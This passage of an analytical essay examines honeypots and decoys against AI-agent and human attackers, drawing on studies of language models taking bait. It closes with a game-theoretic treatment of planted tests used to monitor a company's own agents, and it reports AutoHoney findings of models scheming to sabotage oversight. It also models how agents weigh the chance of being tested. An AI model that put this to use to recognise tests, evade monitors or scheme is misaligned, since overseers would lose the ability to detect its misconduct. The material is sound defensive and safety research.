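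A company can do the same with honeypots. Suppose it has ten departments with 60 real servers each, and 130 honeypots. If it puts 13 in each department, the honeypot share is 0.18 and the skilled human attacks everywhere. If it puts 65 in each of two departments, the share there is 0.52, and the skilled human leaves the 120 real servers there alone. This works only if the attacker knows which two departments have the honeypots. Otherwise the attacker has to assume the average share of 0.18 everywhere. The company announces only each department's share, so the attacker still doesn't know which servers in those two departments are honeypots.

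Whether a defender should reveal or hide such differences depends on whether its average share is above or below the attack threshold. The table shows how the skilled human, whose threshold is 0.50, would treat two networks of equal size.

| Honeypot shares | Average | If the attacker knows only the average | If it knows both shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.40 | Attacks both | Attacks only the network at 0.1 |
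| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.55 | Attacks neither | Attacks only the network at 0.2 |

A defender with too few honeypots to protect everything gains by revealing where they are concentrated, while one with enough to deter attackers on average gains by keeping that secret. The argument for leaving attackers unsure how many honeypots there are is therefore strongest for defenders that already have many.

### Threats that nobody can verify

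An announcement has little effect if attackers have no reason to believe it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, studied this problem for cyberattacks between states. In their game, the defender has either a high or a low ability to retaliate and can send any message about it without penalty. After the attacker decides whether to attack, the defender gets an imperfect alarm and decides whether to retaliate.

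The defender can't reliably reveal its ability, because if attackers believed such messages, every defender would claim to be strong. But the game has equilibria in which the messages are only partly truthful and still reduce attacks. In others, which the paper calls "anti-deterrence", the defender gains by provoking more attacks. A larger share of its alarms are genuine, so it retaliates by mistake less often, and its messages can draw attacks when it is best prepared to respond.

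The model also helps explain how doubt about the consequences can last. In a simpler version, the attacker knows the defender's ability but not whether it will respond to an alarm. Let π₁ be the chance of an alarm after an attack and π₂ the chance of a false alarm. The defender gains r by retaliating correctly and loses w by retaliating wrongly. When the attacker expects to lose by attacking a defender that acts on every alarm, it attacks in equilibrium with probability

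π₂w / (π₁r + π₂w).

At this rate, the defender is indifferent between acting on an alarm and ignoring it. It therefore acts on only some alarms, and the attacker can't predict which.

If r and w are equal and 90 percent of attacks cause an alarm, the attack probability is 10 percent when the false-alarm rate is 10 percent, and about 1.1 percent when the false-alarm rate is 1 percent. Honeypots produce few false alarms, so defenders can act on a honeypot alarm with more confidence, and attackers that know this have more reason not to attack.

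Welburn and colleagues describe an earlier model with several possible attackers in which better detection alone can weaken deterrence. In that model, better detection reliably strengthens deterrence only if the defender also gets better at identifying who attacked. Identifying the attacker is difficult when many operators use the same AI model and attack framework.

### What an attacker can learn by sampling

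An attacker can check some systems for itself instead of relying on the defender's announcements. If it checks 400 systems at random and the true honeypot share is 0.2, the standard error of its estimate is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02.

About two in three such estimates will be within 0.02 of the true share, and 19 in 20 will be within 0.04. The attacker needs far fewer checks for a rough answer, such as whether h is 0.1 or 0.7. If it checks ten systems and assumes h is 0.1 when it finds three honeypots or fewer, and 0.7 otherwise, it will be right about 99 percent of the time.

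These figures assume the checks make no mistakes. With the probe from the earlier example, which flags 80 percent of honeypots and 10 percent of real systems, the standard error after 400 checks rises to 0.03. The attacker must also know those error rates to correct for them. With the much worse error rates that Vero and colleagues measured for one configuration of Gemini CLI, the standard error would be 0.32 and the estimate would be useless.

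Sampling also leads to larger losses if touching a honeypot triggers the full penalty. If the share of honeypots is 0.2, an agent that checks 400 systems would touch about 80 of them. The traceable agent would lose about 4,800 in penalties, while the disposable agent would lose only about 80. An operator could therefore send disposable agents to estimate the share before risking a valuable exploit, which would remove most of the protection that comes from doubt about that share.

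An attacker who knows h exactly still can't tell whether a particular system is real. If h is 0.7, the skilled human may have no way to find the 30 percent of systems worth attacking. Sampling can therefore remove ambiguity about h and still leave the attacker deterred, provided h is above the attacker's threshold. Sampling also makes an honest announcement of h more credible, because attackers can check it.

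Doubt about the consequences is harder to remove by testing. If 1 in 100 contacts with a honeypot has a serious consequence, an attacker has about a 60 percent chance of making 50 contacts without experiencing one. Some consequences also come late. A software vendor may fix a recorded exploit weeks after the attack, and the attacker may never learn how the vendor found out.

Such doubt could deter even the disposable agent's operator. If the operator believed that one honeypot in ten would expose it and cause a loss of 600, and that each of the others would cause a loss of 1, the average penalty would be about 61. Its attack threshold would then fall from 0.98 to about 0.62, the same as the traceable agent's. But the defender would have to make this threat believable, and the operator would have to pass it on to its agents.

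An agent may also fail to connect a consequence with its cause. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran a group of agents on a small language model against a test service that contained a fake credential. Three used it and lost access within a minute of receiving it. They sent 58 more requests, which the service refused, and in some of these they tried the same credential again several minutes later. OpenAI's test agents in the Hugging Face incident made the opposite mistake by treating a nonexistent check as a threat.

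### Professional attackers in the Tularosa study

The Tularosa study tested how doubt affects human attackers. More than 130 professional red-teamers took part in a network penetration test. The researchers separately varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants that there might be deception on it. Some participants therefore received a warning about a network that had no decoys. Comparing them with participants who had neither decoys nor a warning isolates the effect of doubt.

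Decoys hindered the participants' attacks, and combining decoys with a warning affected their behavior most. A warning can therefore make decoys more useful even though it prompts attackers to look for them. The test was authorized, so participants risked neither arrest nor the loss of a secret exploit. Their honeypot penalty, in the model's terms, was small, but the deception still changed their behavior.

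### Language models and obvious bait

Horizon3.ai, which sells security-testing software, and Tracebit, which sells canaries, have since studied how AI attackers react to deception. Their results seem to conflict, and both security companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Tracebit wrote that AI attackers were an "existential threat" to a company like it, because they might recognize decoys that fool people.

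In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3.ai adapted Honeyquest, a test designed for human attackers, to language models. They showed 21 models from ten providers 174 samples of what an attacker might see, such as file listings and web traffic. Some lines contained real weaknesses, some contained traps and some were harmless. The models had to mark the lines worth attacking and the lines that looked like traps. Each model answered each sample three times, for a total of 10,962 answers, which the researchers compared with those of 47 people from the original study. Horizon3.ai summarizes the results in the white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026).

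The models took the bait more than twice as often as the people did, and at a higher rate for every type of trap:

| Where the trap was | Models that took the bait | People who took the bait |
|---|---|---|
| File listings | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings (.htaccess files) | 87% | 54% |
| Web server responses | 84% | 36% |
| Web requests | 70% | 30% |
| Overall | 78.5% | 37% |

The models also identified more of the real weaknesses, 77.6 percent compared with 44 percent for people. The traps distracted people, who targeted these weaknesses 22 percent less often, but had no significant effect on how often the models targeted them.

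When a model mentioned in its reasoning that it suspected a trap, it still took the bait 73.4 percent of the time and avoided it 20 percent of the time. Models that mentioned traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recognized a trap in 98 percent of its reasoning and took the bait 73 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recognized a trap in 10 percent of its reasoning and took the bait 68 percent of the time.

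In some of the examples in *Hacking the Hackers*, however, the model attacked something it had not called a trap. Opus 4.8 attacked a planted weakness after concluding that nothing in the sample looked like deliberate bait. Kimi K2.5 correctly identified two decoy lines, then attacked a different line that it took to be real. If the 73.4 percent includes many cases like Kimi's, it partly measures how often models notice one trap and miss another.

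Roh and colleagues similarly found that ARTEX agents in live attacks reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks with deception, even though the prompt had asked for skepticism. In five of those 30 tasks, the same report correctly labeled another item as a decoy, so spotting one decoy did not make the agents doubt the planted secret.

The white paper also concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting bait, though its own figures give some reason to doubt this. Claude Opus 4.6 took the bait 92 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for Opus 4.7 and 73 percent for Opus 4.8. The rate also fell from 82 percent for GPT-5.4 to 72 percent for GPT-5.5, but it rose from 61 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92 percent for Kimi K2.5. Still, even the lowest rate among the 21 models was well above the human average.

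### A warning during live attacks

Tracebit applied the idea of the Tularosa study to AI agents in June 2026. According to Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, the company tested ten frontier models in 951 attack runs on a simulated AWS account. Agents that gained administrator access took 14 minutes on average. In 95.9 percent of those runs, a canary alerted the defender first, typically about eight minutes before the agent's first critical action.

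Tracebit also warned some agents that they might face deception. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) reports that the warning alone reduced the rate of complete compromise from 20 to 3 percent. Tracebit's July follow-up defines complete compromise as administrator access plus a lasting way back in.

The drop is much too large to be due to chance if each condition had a reasonable number of runs. For example, if about half of the 951 runs included the warning, there were about 14 full compromises with it and 95 without it. But the figure covers only full compromises, the most serious outcome. It excludes cases where an agent read protected data without gaining administrator access, so the warning may have prevented a smaller share of less ambitious attacks.

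Tracebit attributes the effect to uncertainty, saying that an attacker that suspects bait has to slow down and question every resource. On the same page, it also argues that AI agents try everything they can reach because hesitation gains them nothing. Both claims can be true if agents rarely think of decoys until someone mentions them.

The disposable agent's payoffs make the size of the effect hard to explain. A warning about possible decoys should raise an attacker's estimate of h, but hardly to 98 percent. The agents may have planned for the worst case or taken the warning as an instruction to be careful. Giving the share of decoys as a number in the prompt could help separate these explanations. Agents should become more cautious as the number rises if they reason from probabilities, but react much the same way to 5 percent as to 50 percent if they follow the warning's tone.

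### How both results can be right

In Honeyquest, suspicion seems to hardly affect what models do, but Tracebit's result suggests that even a vague warning affects them a great deal. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that Prinos and colleagues noticed this conflict and called for research on whether the environment, the prompt or the traps explain it.

Part of the conflict comes from differences in the two tests' instructions. As hrbrmstr explains, every model in Honeyquest received the same prompt and had to mark possible traps as well as targets, so all of them were warned that there might be traps. Without an unwarned group, the test can't measure the effect of a warning. The models might have taken even more bait if the prompt hadn't mentioned traps.

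The tests also measured different outcomes. Honeyquest counted how often a model chose bait, while the warning result counts how often an agent took over the account. The same agent can touch a decoy early and later give up on a real target because it looks suspicious. Agents also touch decoys outside questionnaires. In November, Tracebit recorded at least one canary contact in each of 59 ARTEX runs with traps. The median time to the first contact was about four minutes or less for five of the six models, and 12 minutes and 36 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

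An agent also has more opportunities to give up because of doubt in a live attack. In Honeyquest, a model answered each question separately, with no tools, memory or consequences, and could mark both the bait and the real weakness in the same answer. An agent attacking a real account must complete a series of steps. If a full compromise took ten steps and a warned agent had a 17 percent chance of giving up at each one, it would complete all ten only 0.83¹⁰, or about 16 percent, as often as an agent that never gave up. This would reduce the rate of full compromise from 20 percent to about 3 percent.

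The 17 percent is close to the 20 percent of cases in which a suspicious model avoided the bait in Honeyquest, though this may be a coincidence. The calculation assumes that the agent has no alternative route and distrusts real resources as often as decoys. Under those assumptions, a small amount of caution that looks unimportant in a single answer can stop most long attacks.

Where the defender puts a trap also matters. In two exploratory sessions, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside a leak that exposed a working key. The agent found the key, took the protected records in six requests and never touched a decoy. In a later experiment with a smaller model, Ghifiardi replaced the leak with a fake key, and the agent used it in 19 of 20 sessions. The first agent may not have suspected the decoys, since it already had what it needed. So when an agent leaves bait alone, it may not have been deterred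 or known there was a trap.

### Whether ignoring suspicion is rational

The disposable agent should often attack even when it suspects a trap, though this looks careless. If it is 90 percent sure that a file is bait, attacking is worth 0.1 × 99 − 0.9 × 2 = 8.1 on average. For the traceable agent, the same attack is worth 0.1 × 99 − 0.9 × 61 = −45. In Honeyquest, marking bait carried no penalty for the model. In one quoted answer, Claude Opus 4.7 seems to reason like the disposable agent, judging an implausibly old server version to be "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing".

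If the models took the bait because doing so carried no penalty, they should have marked nearly all the traps, since even a small chance that a line was real would justify marking it. They left about a fifth of the traps alone, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model may have overlooked some traps or been certain that others were fake. The lack of a relationship between recognizing traps and avoiding them could mean either that the models sensibly ignored a risk that carried no penalty or that they failed to act on their own reasoning.

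Tracebit's experiments are stronger evidence against it. Like the disposable agent that doesn't bother to probe, those agents lost little by touching a canary, so by the same reasoning they should have ignored both the warning and the fake report that labeled real targets as canaries. Instead, the fake report stopped most attacks by four models.

The agents may have had a reason for caution that isn't in the operator's payoffs. In the July study, Tracebit told them to act stealthily where possible. If the June prompt did the same, an agent might have treated detection as a serious failure even though its operator lost almost nothing. An agent that acted as if the penalty were 60 would have an attack threshold of 0.62 instead of 0.98. A vague warning might still not raise the agent's average estimate of h that far. But if the agent also planned for the worst case, the possibility that 70 percent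 of resources were decoys would be enough to stop it.

The results therefore don't support the idea that models generally ignore decoys because they have calculated that they would lose little by being wrong. A direct test would show agents the same bait and vary the loss they are told to expect. If an agent weighs losses and is 90 percent sure the bait is a trap, it should attack when it would lose 2 and stop when it would lose 61. Honeyquest couldn't test this because it used only one prompt.

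An operator can correct its agents' hesitation without knowing the cause. If mistakes do it little harm, it can leave out the warning or tell the agents to keep attacking unless they are almost certain of a trap. Cordeiro and colleagues found that naming specific signs of a honeypot can help an attacker. A general warning seems to hinder the attacker, because it makes an agent doubt real targets without helping it recognize false ones.

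## What the defender should do with decoys

An operator can tell its agents to ignore their doubts, but they will still touch decoys. How early the defender catches them depends mainly on how many decoys the defender places and where.

### Detection has no threshold

On a network of ten real systems, the defender needs 11 decoys to deter the skilled human and 496 to deter the disposable agent. Even one decoy helps with detection, though.

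Suppose that an attacker touches the systems in random order, never the same one twice, until it touches a decoy and the defender expels it. If there are R real systems and D decoys, the decoys divide the attacker's route into D + 1 stretches: one before the first decoy and one after each decoy. Each real system is equally likely to fall into any of these stretches. Before its first decoy, the attacker therefore reaches an average of

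R / (D + 1)

real systems. The table gives this average for ten real systems, along with the chance that an attack goes much worse than average.

| Decoys (D) | Real systems reached on average | Chance that the attacker reaches at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 55% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The formula doesn't include the attack cost, the honeypot penalty or the target value, so five decoys limit the disposable agent as much as they limit the skilled human. The defender doesn't have to estimate what either stands to gain or lose. With D decoys, the chance that the attacker reaches one particular system, such as the customer database, before any decoy is 1/(D + 1), or one in six for five decoys.

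Each additional decoy helps less than the one before. With R real systems, the Dth decoy saves R/(D(D + 1)) of them per attack. For a company with ten real systems, the second decoy saves 1.7 and the tenth only 0.09. If that company expects one intrusion a year and loses $50,000 for each real system the attacker reaches, it should buy 31 decoys at $500 a year each, or nine at $5,000. The best number grows roughly with the square root of the possible loss, so a company with four times as much at stake needs about twice as many decoys.

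The formula holds only if the attacker cannot tell decoys from real systems and the defender responds immediately. During any delay, the attacker reaches more real systems.

The defender also has to make expulsion final by closing the way in and moving any decoy that the attacker has found. With five decoys, an attacker that returns and remembers where the defender caught it can expect to compromise another 1.7 real systems, worth about 165 after attack costs. Returning costs the disposable agent about 1, so it will otherwise keep coming back until it has found every decoy.

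### Putting decoys where the attacker will look

Real attackers don't choose systems at random. An agent that finds a direct route to its target may never touch a decoy beside that route, as happened in Ghifiardi's exploratory sessions. Roh and colleagues cite a similar weakness in AgentTrap, which places decoy addresses next to the vulnerable one and reduced attack success only from 95.8 to 79.2 percent.

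On a larger network, an intruder usually has to pass through several machines to reach a valuable one, and the defender can put decoys along the way. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which the attacker chooses a route and the defender places a limited number of honeypots on the links between machines. The defender should randomize their placement, because an attacker would avoid any link that always had a honeypot.

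Calculating the best odds can take too long if machines keep joining and leaving the network, so Sayed and colleagues tested whether language models could estimate the odds instead. Without special training, none of the ten models did as well as giving every option the same odds. Training on solved examples improved all six models they trained. A company that asks a general chatbot where to put its decoys may therefore do worse than one that chooses at random.

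### What decoys add to ordinary security

After the agent had ignored the decoys, Ghifiardi put a decoy directly in its path and tested how much it added to an ordinary repair. The target was a small service that held protected records. The first version had a debugging page that leaked a real key to the records. The second version had no debugging page. In the third, the page gave out a fake key, and the service cut off anyone who used it. An agent running on a small Qwen model attacked each version 20 times.

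| Version of the service | Successful thefts | Runs in which the attacker lost access |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page gives out a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The fake key prevented no additional thefts because closing the leak had already prevented them all, but it let the defender detect the attacker. With the page removed, the attacker failed but kept its access and could have continued looking for another weakness.

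The service was simple, and the prompt told the agent where to look. With only 20 runs per version, seeing no thefts is consistent with a true theft rate of up to about 16 percent. More importantly, a company can close only the leaks it knows about, and the experiment doesn't show how much theft a decoy prevents when the real weakness is still open.

A separate test on Google's cloud measured how quickly an alarm can take effect. Ghifiardi connected OpenCanary, an ordinary open-source honeypot, to the service's access controls and gave the attacker a valid credential, so that only the alarm could stop it. The attacker logged in to the honeypot, and within 303 milliseconds the service refused its request for the records. Another client completed all 100 of its requests after the attacker lost access. The service also rejected forged alarms, which an attacker could have used to lock out legitimate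 users.

That time comes from a single run, although an earlier version of the software took 266 milliseconds. The system also removed only the client that touched the honeypot, so a defender facing a fleet would still have to find the other agents.

### When a legitimate agent takes the bait

Automatic expulsion relies on legitimate users leaving decoys alone, but an AI agent working for the company may not. In one of Ghifiardi's group tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still opened the debugging page, used the fake key it found there and lost its access. In another test with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the fake key and didn't use it.

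Two tests are too few to show how common this mistake is, but even a low rate could cause many false alarms because most agents on a company's network are legitimate. Suppose there are 1,000 legitimate sessions for every attack, and attackers take the bait 95 percent of the time. If one legitimate session in 1,000 also takes it, about half of all alarms are false, and if one in 100 does, more than 90 percent are.

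Ghifiardi recommends treating a client's use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding with measures that are easy to reverse. The test service suspended clients for 15 minutes, which limits the harm to a legitimate agent but also makes it easy for an attacker to return unless someone investigates during the suspension.

### Moving attackers to a copy

Roh and colleagues tested decoys on applications with unpatched flaws. Before any attack, two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 planned the decoys for each application. One read the code and listed up to ten places an attacker was likely to target. The other designed fake pages, fake credentials and hints leading to them. The researchers did not tell either agent what the actual flaw was.

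A router then monitored each client and classified it as an attacker if it used a fake credential, opened a decoy or sent an attack to one of the most likely targets. The router sent all later requests from that client to an isolated copy of the application. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

| Attacker | Tasks | Without decoys | With decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
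| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

The researchers based the decoys on how Opus attacked the first 40 tasks, so the result on the 20 new tasks is better evidence that the method works elsewhere. In the ARTEX tests, the router typically identified the attacker within half a minute, after five or six requests.

Fake pages and other decoys triggered fewer than half of those identifications, 23 of 51 valid ARTEX runs. In the other 28, the router acted because the attacker had attacked one of the listed targets. A filter that simply blocked the same requests might also have protected the real applications, but Roh and colleagues did not test one.

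The system's weak point is the time before the router identifies an attacker, when the attacker's requests still reach the real application. In two of the 51 runs, ARTEX sent a few attacks to the real application during this time, though none succeeded. The planning agent listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans for the first set of tasks. When it missed that part, protection depended on the attacker first touching a decoy or another listed target. An attacker that already knew about an unlisted flaw might reach it before touching either.

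An attacker could also change its identity. The copy has the same flaws as the real application, so an operator could develop a working attack on the copy, then send it to the original from a new address. The router would recognize the new client immediately only if the attack used a listed target or a fake credential. The experiment assumed that the router always knew which requests came from the attacker, and Roh and colleagues identify this as the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A fleet with many addresses could easily take advantage of that weakness.

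Planning the decoys for each application cost a median of about $2.00 to $2.40 and took a median of 7 to 16 minutes, depending on the set of tests. The company must also run the copy. Adding a third agent to create more decoys during an attack cost a further $1.80 to $1.90 per attack but brought no clear improvement.

### What decoys cost each side

Honeytokens are even simpler to set up. In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys. *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026) quotes the agency's Chris Butera, who recommends them especially to critical infrastructure operators that lack staff or money, and points out that these operators can make their own honeytokens.

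Decoys are particularly useful against intruders who log in with stolen passwords and use the network's own tools, because these intruders look like ordinary users. According to *Learning Cyber Decoy Strategies* (gHale, 2026), the CISA guidance describes decoys as a way to distract attackers, detect them and gather intelligence about them, but does not list deterrence as a purpose.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues propose a measure called the Deception Exchange Rate (DER) to compare what decoys cost each side:

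DER = Σ wᵢBᵢ / C.

Here Bᵢ is the effort attacker i spends in the decoy, and wᵢ is how much that attacker matters to the defender. Effort combines the attacker's time, number of commands, return visits and the complexity of its uploaded files, each measured against the highest value observed. C is the defender's total cost, including equipment, AI, staff time and any added risk.

Cantelli-Forti and colleagues have so far measured only part of what the defender spends, and none of what attackers lose. They built a honeypot in which ordinary software answers familiar commands and a language model answers the rest. By using the model less and shortening its prompts, they cut the average session by 63 percent, from about 13,100 tokens to 4,900. One worked example gives a DER of about 0.5, but the scale is arbitrary, so this doesn't mean the attacker lost half as much as the defender spent. The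 number is useful only for comparing decoys scored the same way.

Time and commands are also poor measures of what an AI attacker loses. A honeypot gets the same credit for occupying a disposable agent for an hour as for occupying a skilled human for an hour, although the human's time is worth far more. The weight wᵢ doesn't correct for this, because it reflects the attacker's importance to the defender, not the value of the attacker's time.

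Vero and colleagues found that, averaged over all pairings of attackers and AI-run honeypots, the attacking agent cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypot. But the honeypot lost this advantage against some inexpensive attackers. When a simple agent running on Gemini 3 Flash attacked a honeypot running on Claude Haiku 4.5, the honeypot cost about 3.6 times as much as the agent. The researchers' basic honeypot reprocessed the whole conversation for every reply, so a more efficient design could be cheaper.

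A company can still benefit from a decoy that costs more to run than the attack. If a honeypot session costs the company $1 and the attacker 30 cents, but the session's alarm saves a server worth $50,000, the session is worth the dollar. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues treat this as a separate condition: the defender should pay for a decoy only if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent.

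### How convincing a decoy has to be

The number of decoys a company needs also depends on what share of them the attacker recognizes before touching them. On a network with ten real systems and five decoys, an attacker that recognized no decoys would reach about 1.7 of the real systems. If it could avoid 24 percent of decoys, the average recognition rate that Vero and colleagues found, it would reach about 2.2. If it could avoid 97 percent, it would reach about 9.3, so the decoys would be nearly useless.

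Some existing honeypots are easy for AI agents to recognize. Vero and colleagues tested two versions of Trapster, an open-source honeypot, and Google's Gemini CLI agent recognized them 97 and 99 percent of the time. Trapster wasn't built to imitate particular applications in detail, so it passed very few of the tests that a real application would pass.

But the agents examined these honeypots before recognizing them. They sent an average of 44 to 47 requests to the Trapster versions. Inside a company's network, the first request would have raised the alarm. A decoy that only has to detect an intruder can therefore be crude on the inside, as long as it looks real from the outside.

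A decoy meant to divert or delay an attacker must stay convincing for longer. One difficulty is replying fast enough. The honeypots in the main tests took a median of 3.3 to 13.7 seconds to reply, depending on their model, and the agents repeatedly mentioned slow replies when explaining why they suspected a honeypot. A faster model cut the delay to 0.6 seconds, and reusing stored replies cut it to 0.2. With the stored replies, however, Gemini CLI recognized the honeypot 79 percent of the time instead of 50 percent.

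Trying to manipulate the attacker can also reveal a honeypot. When Vero and colleagues instructed the honeypots to convince agents that the application was secure, the agents sent more requests on average (101.9, up from 78.5), but they also recognized 45 percent of the honeypots, up from 24 percent. When the honeypots were instructed to try prompt injection, the agents recognized half of them and sent only 49.1 requests on average. A defender that wants an attacker to stay may do better to only imitate the application.

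A honeypot's model can also expose the deception by accident. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues found that some models included their own reasoning in the simulated computer output. One model passed basic checks on 97 percent of its replies when tested alone, but on only about 57 percent inside the honeypot, where it had to answer the less common commands that the ordinary software couldn't handle. Filtering and stricter instructions raised its score to about 100 percent on a set of 13 commands. These automatic checks looked only for obvious mistakes, so they don't show that the replies would fool an attacker looking for a trap.

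### The objection that decoys are a distraction

The strongest practical argument against decoys is that they take attention from other work. Zeltser likes the technology and has followed it through several waves of enthusiasm, but doubts that most companies will adopt it (*Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, 2026). Zeltser has not seen a major security framework, contract or insurance policy that requires decoys, so security teams usually give priority to the measures these do require. Analysts have raised similar doubts for years. One warned in 2021 that decoys won't help a company that hasn't mastered the basics.

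Ghifiardi's experiment supports this view, since closing the leak prevented the thefts and the fake key prevented no others. But the detection formula suggests that the first few decoys can be worth the attention. A company's expected loss is proportional to the number of intrusions times R/(D + 1). Better security that halves the number of intrusions halves the loss, as does the first decoy, so together they reduce it to a quarter. The tenth decoy reduces it by only 9 percent, so at that point the company's time is probably better spent elsewhere.

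This calculation assumes that a person or program acts on every alarm. If a busy team ignores half of them at random and the attacker carries on each time, five decoys will limit the attacker to about 3.3 real systems instead of 1.7. Two decoys would do as well if the team acted on every alarm. A company that can't keep up with its alarms should fix that before buying more decoys.

Zeltser also thinks AI strengthens the case for decoys. Companies cannot patch software as fast as AI finds flaws in it, and a decoy can reveal an intruder who got in through an unpatched flaw. Zeltser recommends adding decoys to projects a team is already working on, such as managing passwords or controlling employees' AI agents. A team that is removing real passwords from shared files, for example, could leave a fake one in each place. This takes little extra work and puts the decoy where an attacker is likely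 to look.

### Matching the use to the attacker

Diversion protects real systems only if the attacker can make a limited number of attacks or the defender keeps it away from those systems. On a network of ten real systems and five decoys, an attacker limited to ten attacks will hit an average of 6.7 real systems, instead of the ten it would hit without decoys. An attacker that can make 15 attacks will hit all ten unless the defender expels it or moves it to a copy. The skilled human, whose attacks cost 20 each, is more likely to face such a limit than either agent.

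The value of delay also depends on the attacker. Delaying an AI agent harms its operator very little, so it helps the defender mainly by giving them time to respond.

The table shows what each attacker means for a company with ten real systems.

| Use | Skilled human | Traceable agent | Disposable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Five decoys limit the attacker to 1.7 real systems on average | As effective, but the response must be faster | As effective for each entry, but the agent will return unless the defender closes the way in |
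| Divert | Uses up one of a limited number of attacks | Works mainly if the defender moves the agent to a copy early | Works mainly with a copy, and a new identity may defeat it |
| Delay | Takes up hours of skilled work | Costs the operator little but gives the defender time | Costs the operator almost nothing, and other agents can continue |
| Deter | Takes 11 decoys | Takes 17 decoys | Takes 496 decoys |

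## Planted tests for AI agents under monitoring

A company can also set decoys for the AI agents it runs. Agents that write code or manage servers often work for hours with little supervision, and they may do something nobody authorized. To check for this, the company can plant opportunities to misbehave among an agent's real tasks, such as a password the task doesn't require or an easy way to disable a safety check. AI developers use similar tests to study models before release. In both cases the agent may suspect a test, much as an attacker may suspect that a server is a trap.

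### The honeypot game inside a company

Most parts of the honeypot game have a counterpart here:

| Honeypot game | Monitoring game |
|---|---|
| Defender | The company that runs the agents |
| Attacker | One of the company's own agents |
| Real system | A real opportunity to break a rule |
| Honeypot | A planted test |
| Honeypot share (h) | The share of such opportunities that are tests |
| Gain from a real system (v − c) | The agent's gain from the forbidden act (g) |
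| Honeypot penalty (f) | The agent's loss from being caught (f) |
| No counterpart | The weight the agent gives to real harm (m) |

The last term, m, is new because an outside attacker loses nothing by damaging a real system. Developers train models to avoid causing harm, but how well a model learns this can vary. Like the other payoffs, m describes how the agent chooses and doesn't require it to have feelings about harm.

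The penalty may also be much larger than for a disposable agent. A company's agents are copies that share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so one failure can lead the developer to retrain or withdraw all of them. In the fleet formula, f = kdr, k then counts every copy in use. But f restrains an agent only as far as the agent takes it into account. If what happens to the other copies doesn't influence the agent's choices, f may be close to zero whatever the company threatens to do.

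### When suspicion restrains an agent

Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to being in a test. The forbidden act brings it a gain of g. With probability 1 − p the opportunity is real and the harm counts as a loss of m. With probability p it is a test, and being caught counts as a loss of f. The agent acts when

g > (1 − p)m + pf.

The right side equals m + p(f − m), so it rises with p only if f > m. Suspecting a test therefore restrains an agent that gives more weight to being caught than to real harm, but encourages one that gives more weight to real harm, because a test seems to offer the gain without the harm. The table shows the expected loss for four agents with g = 5.

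| Weight on real harm (m) | Loss from being caught (f) | Expected loss at p = 0.2 | Expected loss at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2, so it acts | 8, so it refrains |
| 10 | 2 | 8.4, so it refrains | 3.6, so it acts |
| 10 | 10 | 10, so it refrains | 10, so it refrains |
| 2 | 2 | 2, so it acts | 2, so it acts |

The first agent changes its behavior at p = 0.5 and the second at p = 0.625. The second would never commit the act if it were sure that the harm was real, but it is still dangerous because it can be 80 percent sure that it is being tested and be wrong.

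Monitoring real work can deter the first agent. If the company catches a real violation with probability d, the agent expects to be caught with probability p + (1 − p)d instead of p. With d = 0.6, the first agent's expected loss at p = 0.2 rises from 2 to 6.8, so it refrains. The second agent's expected loss at p = 0.8 rises only from 3.6 to 3.84, so it still acts.

### What the agent gains in a test

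The condition assumes that the agent gets g even in a test. That fits an agent whose aim is to finish its assigned task, since a simulated task can be finished too. It doesn't fit an agent that wants some effect in the world, such as moving money to an account, because a fake transfer gains it nothing. Such an agent acts when

(1 − p)(g − m) > pf.

With m = 0, f = 10 and g = 5, the agent acts only while p is below one third. If m is greater than g, it never acts. Suspecting a test never makes this agent more likely to act, so the risk of more harm when an agent believes it is in a test comes from agents that are too eager to finish the task, not from agents with secret plans for the real world.

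The gain from breaking a rule also depends on the agent's other options, and is smaller if the agent can report that the task is impossible and stop without penalty. Lowering g from 5 to 1 would make each of the four agents in the table refrain at both values of p. The company can lower the gain without knowing which kind of agent it has, which it would need to know to influence the agent through suspicion.

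### Planted tests in working code

*AutoHoney* describes an automated system that tests models by creating opportunities for scheming in four production codebases. Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that the model's designers don't want. For example, a model might get a chance to sabotage an oversight mechanism while tidying up code.

The models' conflicting goals in this study came from the researchers, who supplied them through system prompts, planted documentation or cues in the code, and varied how strongly these pushed the model. Whether the model had such a goal, how serious a threat it faced and how broad its task was all strongly predicted scheming, while urgency mattered little. Having a goal mattered more than what the goal was, and even one as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming.

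Models that recognized the test usually schemed less, as the condition predicts if f is greater than m or if the model's goal requires an effect that it can't get in a test. Some models recognized the test and took the bait anyway. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the study is better evidence of how awareness changes a scheming model's behavior than of how often models scheme.

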